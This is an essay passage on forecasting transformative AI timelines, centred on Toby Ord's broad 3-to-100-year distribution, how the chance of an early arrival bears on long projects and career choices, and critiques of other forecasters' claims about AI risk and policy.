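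Their practical advice is to separate policies that make sense whenever AGI arrives from those that make sense only for certain dates. Like the small team in the example above, expertise in testing AI systems is useful in either case. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI arrives early, and a wait-and-see approach to the workforce makes sense only if it arrives late. For policies that depend on the date, they suggest deciding in advance what would prompt a review. Their examples include AI that can complete several-week software projects without help and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. By November 2026, METR's measurements had reached about one working week.

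Sarma and colleagues don't want such thresholds to trigger policies automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and none of these events changed policy much on its own. They also acknowledge that preparations take time, and that if AGI arrives within a few years, much of what they recommend may come too late.

### A distribution from 3 to 100 years

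In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, but attaches very little importance to that date. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after March 2026, leaving a 10% chance that it arrives before about 2029 and a 10% chance that it takes until after 2126.

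One of his reasons is that well-informed people disagree. A forecaster who gives a narrow range of dates has to believe that almost everyone outside it is wrong, although many of them are just as clever and know things that the forecaster doesn't. This argument assumes that the forecasters are equally reliable. On short-term questions, people who expected slow progress in AI seem to have done worse recently than people who expected fast progress, which is a reason to give the first group less weight.

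Ord's other reason is that the supposed opponents also have broad distributions. When he wrote, Kokotajlo had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but also gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. By Ord's calculation, Kokotajlo's distribution put 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on later ones. Planning only for the most likely term would have ignored almost two thirds of the probability.

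Ord warns against treating such uncertainty as permission to believe whatever is convenient. If volcanologists give a 20% chance that a volcano will erupt next year, they also find it credible that it won't, but that doesn't justify the mayor of the town below in carrying on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear up is no better, since by then it may be too late to prepare.

Ord illustrates what a broad distribution means in practice with the decision whether to write a book. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have some influence. Ord thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time and make the book useless. That leaves the book with about 80% of the value it would have if AI were not an issue. A loss of a fifth is often too small to change the decision, because a person's best option may be several times better than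 the next. Ord guesses that when someone's best project takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI.

The calculation is simple, but it depends heavily on the chance of an early arrival. The table gives the value that a five-year project keeps. Its last column compares a project that helps only if transformative AI arrives within five years with one that helps only if it arrives later. It shows how large the first project's benefit must be, relative to the second's, for the two to have equal expected value.

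| Chance of arrival within five years | Value a five-year project keeps | Benefit the early project needs, relative to the late one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 4 times |
| 50% | 50% | Equal |
| 80% | 20% | A quarter |

One reader of Ord's post agreed with much of it but thought that most people should still concentrate on short timelines. The reader gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and argued that work aimed at an early arrival also does more good, because fewer people have had time to do it, it has to suit a world more like today's, and an early arrival is more dangerous. Most of this work, the reader added, would still be useful if AI came later. Someone who accepts the 50% should prefer the early project if it would do even slightly more good than the alternative, but someone with Ord's 20% would need it to do four times as much, which is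 possible but harder to establish.

MacAskill and Taylor (2026), in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, dispute that the advantage exists, and want people to consider what they are good at and what would happen without them, as well as when AI might arrive. Ord accepts more of the objection. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), he agreed that work for short timelines tends to be more concrete and more neglected, and said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, although his median was still 2038. He recommends that people specialise, with some preparing for an early arrival and others for a late one. He thinks it is a mistake to treat one date as certain and have everyone prepare for it.

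That is sensible advice for a large group, but it doesn't settle how many people should work on each. That number depends on the chance of an early arrival, so the group needs at least a rough forecast.

### When a forecast is empty

A forecast is empty if no observation would change it and no decision depends on it. "AGI will arrive eventually" is close to empty, because no number of years without AGI would refute it and nobody would act differently because they believed it. By this test, a forecast can be vague or very wide and still have content, and giving a precise date does not guarantee any.

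Ord's forecast is uncertain but not hopeless, because it affects his decisions and can change with evidence. If he thought the chance of transformative AI within five years was 80% instead of 20%, he would have much less reason to write a book. If transformative AI has not arrived by March 2031, he can rule out the 20% he assigned to those years, and the chance of it arriving by his median date falls from 50% to 37.5%, even if nothing else has changed. Ord also told Wiblin he thinks much depends on whether AI can improve through many small adjustments or needs rare creative ideas, which models had not yet shown they could produce. If an AI came up with such an idea, his date should move earlier.

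The weak point in Ord's forecast is its milestone, because people could argue for years about whether an AI would be able to take over the world, just as they now argue about whether AGI is here. Ord replies that a sharper definition would miss what matters. If he forecast when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, the date might depend on a few jobs reserved for humans for legal reasons. That is a fair defence, but with the vaguer milestone, some of the evidence against his forecast could be hard to recognise.

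Narayanan and Kapoor come out less well when they make a forecast of their own. They advise governments to choose policies that would be helpful across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one, which is close to RAND's advice. But they also say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. This forecast isn't empty, because important decisions depend on it, but it is harder to find an observation that would change it. They describe their case against extinction estimates as empirical and allow that better methods might appear, but they don't say in the essay what evidence would show that restrictions reduce the risk. They promise to argue the point in a later essay. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. By the standard Narayanan and Kapoor apply to other forecasters, a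 government that relied on their claim would owe the public the same kind of explanation.
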